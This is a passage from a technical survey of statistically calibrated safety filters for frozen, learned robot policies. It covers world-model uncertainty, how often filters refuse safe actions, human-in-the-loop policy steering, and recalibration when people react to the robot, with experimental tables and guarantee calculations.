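This is the strongest guarantee among the systems described here, and it needs the most prior knowledge. The user has to know the robot's dynamics and the limits of any disturbance, have some sensors that never fail, and know the true state during calibration. The controller also does its own planning, and only the vision network is pretrained. An arm that pulls blocks from a tower using camera images doesn't meet these conditions.

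### Treating the unfamiliar as unsafe

For such robots, researchers also train a model of the dynamics. This world model is a network that compresses camera images into a latent state (a list of numbers) and predicts how an action will change that state. A latent safety filter applies reachability analysis inside the world model. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains on rollouts simulated by the model to avoid failure, which produces both a value function and a fallback policy.

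The filter inherits the world model's mistakes. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car and a forbidden zone absent from the training data. When the car entered the zone in the model's predictions, the model moved it to a safe place in the next frame, so driving in looked harmless.

Their system, UNISafe, adds an ensemble of five to ten small networks that also predict the next latent state. Their disagreement $u$, measured so as to exclude inherent randomness, serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The margin used in the reachability analysis becomes

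$$\tilde\ell(z,u) = \min\big\{ \ell(z),\; \kappa\,(\varepsilon - u) \big\} ,$$

where $\ell(z)$ comes from a classifier trained on labelled failures and $\kappa$ is a positive constant. A predicted step with disagreement above $\varepsilon$ now counts as a failure. The fallback policy learns to avoid such steps in advance, just as it avoids known hazards. The uncertainty score therefore affects the value function and the fallback as well as the alarm.

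Seo and colleagues set the threshold $\varepsilon$ by conformal prediction on held-out trajectories. For a real arm playing the block game Jenga, they used 30 trajectories and chose $\varepsilon$ so that, with probability at least 90%, a new trajectory like those in the training data has at least 90% of its steps below $\varepsilon$. This limits false alarms only loosely, because a 100-step trajectory may exceed the threshold ten times and still count as covered. Calibrating on each trajectory's maximum score gives a stricter guarantee, but it raised the threshold so much that too many unfamiliar steps passed. The guarantee doesn't cover missed hazards or the fallback policy, and Seo and colleagues describe it as applying to one component, not to the whole system.

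In a simulated test, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three while keeping the top block on the bottom one. One base policy was a diffusion policy trained on 200 safe trajectories.

| Filter on the diffusion policy | Success | Failure | Time-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 44% | 4% |
| Latent filter without uncertainty | 42% | 51% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 57% | 15% | 28% |

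UNISafe lowered the failure rate by 29 percentage points but raised success by only 5. Most of the prevented failures became attempts that ran out of time. The filter without uncertainty did more harm than good, so we can't assume a learned fallback is safe.

On the real arm, the researchers replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had toppled the Jenga tower. The tower fell in 8% of replays with UNISafe and in 82% with the filter that ignores uncertainty. Because every recording was of a failure, the test doesn't measure how often UNISafe disrupts attempts that would have succeeded.

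UNISafe treats its fallback as unreliable if the fallback's action would raise the disagreement above $\varepsilon$. The robot then halts and a person has to step in. Halting works for an arm beside a tower, but a drone in flight needs a better option.

### When the world model is confidently wrong

Ensemble members trained on the same data can agree on a wrong prediction. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on a simulated car and then added a slippery area that made the car 1.5 times as fast. UNISafe's ensemble disagreement score stayed below its threshold until the car hit an obstacle.

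Their own filter measures how wrong the world model has just been. At each step it compares the predicted latent state $\hat z_t$ with the state $z_t$ that the encoder infers from the new image, and records the error $\lVert z_t - \hat z_t \rVert$. Adaptive conformal inference turns these errors into a radius $r$. The filter then uses the lowest value within that radius of the next predicted state:

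$$\bar V(\hat z_{t+1}) = \min_{\lVert z - \hat z_{t+1} \rVert \le r} V(z) .$$

Small errors hardly change the value. In the slippery area the errors grew, the worst case became much worse, and the fallback steered the car away in time. However, the approach is reactive, because the first large error appears only after the car has entered the slippery area. The car would have no time to turn if there were an obstacle just past the edge.

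The method caps the radius at a limit calibrated on complete trajectories. In the test on a real arm, this calibration used 30 trajectories, and the resulting theorem says that in at least 75% of trajectories, the prediction error exceeds the radius in at most

$$45\% + \frac{17}{T}$$

of the $T$ steps. For ten seconds at 15 steps per second, that is about 56%. The guarantee therefore allows the true latent state to lie outside the filter's safety region more than half the time. It also concerns prediction errors only, and Cao and Bansal state that their method provides no formal safety guarantee.

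The evidence for the filter is experimental. A real robot arm had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, and the researchers replayed 20 recorded successes and 20 recorded failures in each of three conditions, with four filters. When the tomato was jerked out of the pan, both this filter and UNISafe rescued many of the failed attempts. When the camera images arrived late, the best competing filter rescued half as many as this one. This filter took about 40 milliseconds per decision, compared with 17 or 18 for the others, but that is still fast enough for 15 decisions per second.

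Timing mattered in a second experiment, where a simulated arm controlled by a diffusion policy had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. A latent filter without adaptation intervened only after the vase had tilted too far to save. The adaptive filter intervened earlier and then returned control to the policy. Under altered timing and delayed images, UNISafe had the fewest failures but often stalled because it kept classifying the situation as unfamiliar. Some attempts with the adaptive filter also remained unfinished, because the fallback left the arm in positions from which the diffusion policy had never learned to continue.

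### How many safe actions a filter has to refuse

An overcautious filter can prevent all harm and still make a robot useless. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, trace part of this caution to the latent state. If the encoder encodes a safe situation and a dangerous one identically, the filter has to treat them alike.

They measure the effect by dividing latent states and actions into cells of similar cases and computing the overlap, which is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a dangerous one. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no dangerous action in the data must refuse at least this share of the safe actions. If 60 of 100 safe actions share a cell with a dangerous one, the filter refuses at least those 60.

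Their test used a ball in a simulated maze, with braking as the fallback. An action counts as a hazard if the ball touches a wall or a movable block during the action or while braking afterwards, so the label already reflects recoverability. The threshold comes from conformal calibration on hazards, as with a missed-failure guarantee. If braking from a recoverable state always keeps the ball in recoverable states, then

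$$P(\text{the next action leaves the recoverable states}) \le \delta .$$

This result combines a conformal threshold with a fallback and doesn't require a correct world model. At the 2% level used in the test, it needs at least 49 hazards for calibration. The guarantee covers only one action at a time. If 16.8% of proposals are hazards, as in the random actions recorded for the study, at most 0.34% of all actions are accepted hazards, but this risk can add up to 20% over 60 actions.

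Mootz and colleagues compared three encoders at the same 2% level. The first came from a world model trained without safety labels, and the second from a world model trained with the labels added. The third was a separate small network trained only on the labels.

| Filter | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Goals reached | Episodes with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
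| None | – | – | – | 72% | 48% |
| World model's encoder | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% | 4% |
| World model trained with labels | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% | 1% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% | 7% |

All three filters accepted about 2% of hazards overall, as guaranteed. But the filter using the first encoder accepted 15% of the hazards caused by the block, because that encoder had dropped the block's position. The researchers built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one and dangerous in the other. The filter using the first encoder made the same decision for both scenes in every pair.

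A frozen base policy may also fail to encode an obstacle that is clearly visible in the camera image, because its training usually involves no safety labels. If so, no probe on its activations could detect the obstacle, however many labelled rollouts the user collects. A separate network that takes the images as input could detect it, but the evidence for this remedy comes from a single simulated maze.

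### Acting, asking or requesting training

A filter can also choose among several actions from the base policy before it turns to a fallback. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, do this with a frozen diffusion policy and a person as the fallback. Their system works in these steps:

1. The policy samples ten action sequences, and a world model predicts the images that each would produce.
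2. A vision-language model describes every predicted outcome in words, for example "the robot puts the cup in the left bin".
3. The same kind of model assigns a probability to each description as a match for the user's instruction, and to the option "none of the above".
4. A conformal threshold turns these probabilities into a prediction set.

If the set contains a single action, the robot carries it out. If it contains several options, the robot asks the user which one they meant. If it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks a person to take over. The person's corrections then train a residual policy on top of the frozen base policy.

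Because the score is one minus the lowest probability given to any correct option at any stage of the task, the guarantee covers all correct options together. With 80 annotated scenes and instructions, the set contains every correct option with probability at least 85%. When it does and has only one member, that member is correct. The guarantee assumes that the predicted images and their descriptions are accurate, which is doubtful for tasks with delicate contact.

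The language model's raw probabilities were overconfident, especially for vague instructions. Yuan and colleagues therefore have the model first list possible interpretations, such as the user being left-handed or right-handed, and then average over them. This reduces unnecessary questions without affecting the validity of the guarantee.

They tested the system on a real arm that put a cup into one of two bins. Half of the 40 instructions were ambiguous.

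| System | Right action | Wrong action | Asked for a person's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy alone | 35% | 65% | 0% |
| Same approach, uncalibrated | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| Calibrated, with questions | 75% | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| After residual training | 85% | 15% | 0% |

Residual training raised the success rate, but it also doubled the number of wrong actions, from three to six, because the robot no longer called for help. These numbers are small, and both rates are consistent with an 85% guarantee. An error rate of 15% may be acceptable when the error is a cup in the wrong bin, but not when it is a collision. People had to control the arm for about 6% of the time, compared with 16% when disagreement in an ensemble of policies triggered the requests. (This count treats a question as a single control step.)

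### Data beyond the base policy

All of these systems need data that a base policy's weights don't supply, and the guarantees they buy differ widely.

| System | Additional data or knowledge | What the guarantee limits |
|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues | Known dynamics; calibration runs with true states, including faults | Probability of leaving the safe states during a run |
| UNISafe, Seo and colleagues | 720 trajectories with failure labels for Jenga, 90 of them failures; 30 more for calibration | Share of familiar steps flagged as unfamiliar |
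| Adaptive filter, Cao and Bansal | 500 labelled trajectories for the tomato task, 150 of them failures; 30 more for calibration | How often prediction errors exceed a radius |
| Safety encoder, Mootz and colleagues | 3,000 episodes with a label for every action | Probability of accepting a hazardous action |
| Policy steering, Yuan and colleagues | 350 trajectories for the world model, including 100 demonstrations; 80 annotated scenes; a person on call | Probability that a correct option is missing |

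The policy-steering study had the demonstrations, but 250 of its 350 trajectories were the policy's own rollouts. A user without demonstrations could collect more rollouts, though fewer would succeed if the policy is weak.

In the simplest filter for a frozen policy, the user calibrates one of the policy's own scores on failures and stops the arm when that score triggers an alarm. This requires no world model and suits a robot that sorts cups at a table, where stopping the arm harms nobody. A robot that is pouring hot water or balancing on two legs needs a fallback that can finish the movement safely, and the user has to test that fallback separately.

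## Does the filter invalidate its own calibration?

A user normally calibrates an alarm on rollouts that the alarm can't interrupt, because stopping a rollout hides how it would have ended. Once the alarm controls a safety filter, it changes the robot's actions and therefore the scores that follow. Whether the calibration stays valid depends on what happens after the alarm goes off.

### When the first alarm ends the rollout

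The guarantee carries over if the robot stops at the first alarm and the rollout ends there. The proof compares two runs of the same attempt, one with the filter and one without. Both use the same randomness, including the starting position, the sensor noise, the random numbers for sampling actions and the intentions of people nearby. The filter passes every action unchanged until the first alarm, so the two runs have the same observations, actions and scores up to the step at which the score first exceeds the threshold. The alarm therefore sounds in the filtered run exactly when it would have sounded in the unfiltered one.

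If the alarm is calibrated on successful runs, it stops at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the attempts that would have succeeded. If it is calibrated on failed runs, the missed-failure guarantee also holds, because a run without an alarm is identical to the unfiltered run.

Scores that need repeated sampling slow the robot down, so the calibration rollouts should run with the monitor on but disconnected from the controls, so that they include the same delay. Every later rollout must also start the way the calibration rollouts did. If the robot stops halfway through folding a towel, someone has to lay the towel out again before the next rollout.

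Recalibrating on filtered rollouts is a mistake, even in this favourable case, because the remaining successes all have scores below the old threshold. Each time the user resets the threshold to the 95% quantile of those scores, the alarm cuts off another 5% of the remaining successes. After ten calibrations, it stops $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%, of the attempts that would have succeeded.

### When the base policy gets control back

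Many filters return control to the base policy after an intervention. The robot may then be in a position that the base policy would never have reached by itself, as happened with Cao and Bansal's simulated arm. The calibration set contains no scores from such positions.

The filtered and unfiltered runs differ only if an alarm sounds, so the total variation distance between their distributions is at most the intervention rate. This bound can be weak. In the earlier example with 22 interventions and 2 missed failures per 100 attempts, if the filter returned control after each intervention, all 22 attempts could fail later without a second alarm. Up to 24 attempts would then fail undetected, more than the 20 that fail without a filter.

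A user can extend the first-alarm argument by letting the fallback return control to the policy only once per attempt. The part of the attempt after that return counts as a new rollout with its own threshold, and the next alarm ends the attempt. The user calibrates this threshold on continuations that start where the fallback stops. A 5% false-alarm rate requires 19 successful continuations. If the filter intervenes in 22% of attempts and half of the continuations succeed, collecting them takes about 173 attempts.

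Filters that correct actions continuously, such as control barrier functions, may leave no long stretch of actions unaltered. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026) studies such corrections for adaptive cruise control. Its whole-episode calibration requires a frozen filter, a fixed time horizon and fixed rules for resetting and ending an episode. If the user then uses the calibrated threshold to adjust the filter, the episodes change, and the guarantee requires fresh calibration or an additional bound.

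### When people react to the robot

Other people and machines are another source of change, because they react to the robot. A pedestrian may cross earlier if a car hangs back, or jump aside if it comes close. Adding a safety margin changes the car's policy, which changes how pedestrians behave and therefore the margin the car needs.

Suppose a car stays $r$ metres away from a pedestrian's predicted path, and 90% of pedestrians stay within $1.3 - 0.3r$ metres of the prediction, so they deviate more when the car comes closer. With a cautious margin of 2 metres, the calibrated deviation is only 0.7 metres. If the user adopts 0.7 metres as the new margin, the car drives closer and the deviation grows to 1.09 metres, so the new margin is too small. Further recalibrations give margins of 1.09 metres, which is too large, and 0.97 metres, which is too small. The margins approach 1 metre, the only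 margin that equals the deviation it causes.

### Correcting the margin before each update

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, correct the margin before the next policy runs. Let $q$ be the calibrated deviation under the current margin $r$, and let $\kappa$ bound how much the deviation can change per metre of change in the margin. The new margin has to satisfy

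$$r_{\text{new}} \ge q + \kappa\, \lvert r_{\text{new}} - r \rvert .$$

For $\kappa < 1$, the smallest solution is

$$r_{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{q + \kappa r}{1+\kappa} & \text{if } q \le r \\[2ex] \dfrac{q - \kappa r}{1-\kappa} & \text{if } q > r . \end{cases}$$

In the example, $\kappa = 0.3$ gives the correct margin, $(0.7 + 0.6)/1.3 = 1$ metre, in a single step. A user who wrongly believes that $\kappa$ is 0.1 gets a margin of 0.82 metres, but pedestrians would then deviate by up to 1.05 metres.

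Their theorem guarantees, with confidence $1-\delta$ over the draw of the calibration data, that the next policy is safe in at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of runs. It assumes independent runs under each policy, known limits on how strongly the car and the pedestrians respond, a starting margin already known to be safe, and a planner that can find a route with the new margin. The confidence applies to a single update, so at $\delta = 5\%$, the confidence that 20 consecutive updates are all sound may be as low as $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%.

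The method also uses a general-purpose inequality that requires at least 150 runs per update for $\alpha = 10\%$ and $\delta = 5\%$. An exact binomial calculation needs only 29.

In a simulated car-and-pedestrian task with 1,000 runs per update and a 90% coverage target, the margin settled near 0.78 and the pedestrian stayed within it often enough to meet the target. Recalibrating without the correction caused coverage to fall almost to zero in the early rounds. Calibrating once, on pedestrians who ignored the car, gave a margin of 0.54 and coverage near zero throughout.

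The hard part is finding $\kappa$, the product of the planner's sensitivity to the margin and the pedestrian's sensitivity to the plan. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give a formula for the pedestrian's sensitivity that compounds the possible effect at every time step. For their simulated pedestrian, the formula gives about 190, even on paths that never come within 0.8 metres of the car. By that figure, changing the car's velocity by 1 metre per second could shift the pedestrian by about 190 metres within five seconds. The car never repels the pedestrian at more than 1 metre per second, so the true difference cannot exceed 10 metres.

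They suggest estimating both sensitivities instead, from the steepest change observed over a grid of margins. This lowers the confidence slightly and requires runs with margins that nobody has certified yet. It also requires comparing the same pedestrian, with the same intentions, under two policies, which is possible in a simulator but not on a real street.

### Repeating calibration until the margin settles

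Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, do not need to know the sensitivity. They run the controller, recalibrate on the new runs, move the margin most of the way to the new value, and repeat until the margin hardly changes. The safety guarantee applies only at the fixed point, where the margin no longer changes the behaviour it was calibrated on. Earlier rounds have no guarantee, and in their experiments the first round ran without any margin.

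Their convergence theorem requires each change in behaviour to cause a smaller change in the next round, as measured by the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance outcomes must move to turn one distribution into the other. They argue that, under mild assumptions, the calibrated margin changes by no more than this distance, but it can change by much more. Suppose the prediction error is zero in 90.1% of runs and one metre in the rest, so the 90% quantile is zero. If the error rises to one metre in another 0.2% of runs, the Wasserstein distance is only 2 millimetres, but the quantile jumps to one metre. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use a sounder condition for their own convergence result, which directly limits how fast the required margin changes with the margin in use.

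The experiments simulated vehicles crossing each other's paths, with 1,000 calibration runs done either all at once or in four rounds of 250. Only one vehicle used a calibrated margin in the two-vehicle test, while all three did in the three-vehicle test.

| Calibration | Vehicles | Prediction errors above the margin (target) | Collisions | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | – | 43% | 57% |
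| Once | 2 | 0.3% (15%) | 0% | 90.5% |
| Repeated | 2 | 12.4% (15%) | 0.5% | 96.5% |
| Repeated, with a retrained predictor | 2 | 4.1% (15%) | 1.5% | 97% |
| Once | 3 | 40.4% (10%) | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| Repeated | 3 | 11.0% (10%) | 1% | 87.5% |
| Repeated, with a retrained predictor | 3 | 7.1% (10%) | 0% | 97% |

A single calibration was far too cautious with two vehicles and far too lax with three, so a user can't predict the direction of the error. Repeating the calibration helped in both cases. However, the table is based on individual predictions, while under the guarantee a whole run is a miss if any prediction in it is wrong by more than the margin, so the share of missed runs is probably higher than the share of missed predictions.

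With three vehicles, the margin also started changing again when Binny and Dixit continued without retraining the predictor. So a margin that stays the same for one round may not have stabilized.

### Solving the circle inside the planner

*Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs no new runs after each change of policy. A network forecasts a pedestrian's path from the current situation and the car's planned speeds. The method divides these inputs into small regions, each with its own error margin. Since a new plan may fall into another region, the planner alternates between improving the plan and looking up the margin until the plan and margin are consistent.

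Within a region, the car may encounter different situations during use than during calibration. Wang and colleagues assume that the distributions of forecast errors at two inputs differ in total variation by at most $L_R$ times the distance between the inputs. The shift within a region of diameter $\Delta$ is then at most $L_R \Delta$. They raise the calibration level by this amount, as Cauchois and colleagues do for an assumed radius.

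The simulated car had a collision rate of about 3.5% with ordinary calibration ($L_R = 0$) and 0.3% with a large enough $L_R$. In another test with five pedestrians, the method succeeded in 99.5% of 200 runs, compared with 92.5% for adaptive conformal prediction, and the car also drove faster. Planning took about 110 milliseconds, three times as long as with the competing method.

The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. It allows a 15% error rate at each of ten future steps, so it gives no useful bound for all ten together. The 200,000 calibration examples also aren't independent if they are overlapping windows cut from longer recordings, which the paper permits.

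The paper suggests estimating $L_R$ from past data or from physical limits on how people move, but acknowledges that the assumption can fail when a pedestrian abruptly switches from yielding to crossing. The method also relies on people reacting the same way whenever the situation and the car's plan are the same. Pedestrians who learn over several weeks that the car always gives way would break this assumption.

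### Teams of robots

*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) extends the correction to cooperating robots that calibrate by exchanging messages with their neighbours. Robots on the same mission influence each other, so a whole mission counts as one data point. The score for each type of robot is the largest error among robots of that type, or the second largest if the user allows one robot to exceed its margin.

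This also avoids a mistake in a drone experiment by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, who calibrated a separate 90% margin for each of five other drones and used the largest. Each drone then stays within its predicted region in 90% of flights, but if the errors fall in different flights, at least one drone could leave its region in half of all flights.

Cherenson and Panagou add a sensitivity term for each type of robot and prove that coverage holds after every update, again with a stated confidence. If no margin satisfies the condition, the robots return to an initial margin that the user must already know is safe.

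For six simulated drones sharing a load, the sensitivities derived from the equations of motion and known limits on the disturbances were 0.11 for light drones and 0.32 for heavy ones. Estimates from pairs of simulations with the same randomness stayed below both values. After five updates with 500 missions each, coverage was 99.9% for the light drones and 96.1% for the heavy ones, against a target of 90%. The light drones' margin fell from 1.5 to 0.16 newtons, but the heavy drones' margin fell only to 1.48.

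In a test of robots moving in formation, the sensitivities were 9.4 and 10.3, and the paper does not derive them. At 10.3, an update closes at most $1/11.3$, or 9%, of the gap between the current margin and a lower calibrated value. For any sensitivity of 1 or more, the condition has no solution if the calibrated value exceeds the current margin, so the margin cannot grow by a small amount and the robots have to start again from the initial margin. Without the correction, though, coverage fell below the target.

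### Does this work for a black-box policy?

In the drone experiment by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, the base policy was learned, and a filter changed its actions only as much as the margin required. Over five updates, the margin shrank from 8 metres to about 1, and the drone made more progress towards its goal. The base policy can therefore be a black box, but the filter still needed the drone's equations of motion and a forecast of the other drones' paths.

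The experiment is weak evidence for safety, since all four methods avoided every collision, probably because the other drones had learned to keep out of the way. The researchers set $\kappa$ to 0.6 without deriving it, but their convergence theorem requires a value below 1/3. The safety theorem also treats a policy as a fixed sequence of commands, whereas this filter reacts to the drone's current state.

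For a camera-based arm, the sensitivity would have to include the network's response. Moving the arm slightly changes the image slightly, and a policy that can pass an obstacle on either side may then switch sides. An alarm threshold makes this worse because its effect is abrupt. If the score is 0.80, raising the threshold from 0.79 to 0.81 lets the arm continue instead of stopping it.

The same-randomness argument gives a bound that can replace the sensitivity. If the complete system runs with the same randomness under its current threshold and under a candidate threshold, the two runs are identical until a step where the score lies between the thresholds, because the filter decides differently only at such a step. The total variation distance between the two rollout distributions is therefore at most the share of rollouts that contain such a step. The user can count these rollouts in recordings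 of the current system, without outcome labels.

If 6 of 200 independent rollouts contain one, the share is 3%, with a 95% upper bound of 5.8%. At that confidence level, changing the threshold can raise the system's failure rate by at most 5.8 percentage points. The user has to choose the candidate threshold before looking at the recordings. The bound still holds if people react during a rollout, but not if the base policy or the fallback changes.

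### Testing the complete system

The plain alternative is to freeze the policy, the alarm, the fallback and the rule for returning control, and then run them together. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) does this for a controller that switches to a safety filter. If $k$ of $N$ independent runs under the conditions of use enter a failure state, it gives

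$$P(\text{safe}) \sim \text{Beta}(N-k,\; k+1) .$$

The true safety probability is a fixed number, so the formula is best read as a confidence statement. Read this way, it gives the same lower limit as the Clopper–Pearson bound on the failure rate. With 3 failures in 300 runs, we have 95% confidence that the safety probability is at least 97.4%.

This test requires no sensitivity constant, no equations of motion and no explicit margin. The rollouts already include the states that follow an intervention and the reactions of people nearby. The test also needs far fewer runs. Twenty-nine runs without a failure are enough to show 90% safety with 95% confidence, which takes about an hour at two minutes per run. The car-and-pedestrian study used 1,000 runs in each of 20 rounds, which would take a real robot four weeks at the same pace.

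The disadvantage is that the user has to run the system before it has a guarantee, whereas the corrected margins provide one before each new policy runs. But with a 10% tolerance, that guarantee permits about 100 unsafe runs in every round of 1,000. A user who can't accept failures during testing can start with a filter that ends the rollout at the first alarm, if stopping is safe, because calibrating that filter on unfiltered rollouts remains valid. Allowing the filter to return control creates a new system, which needs its own test.
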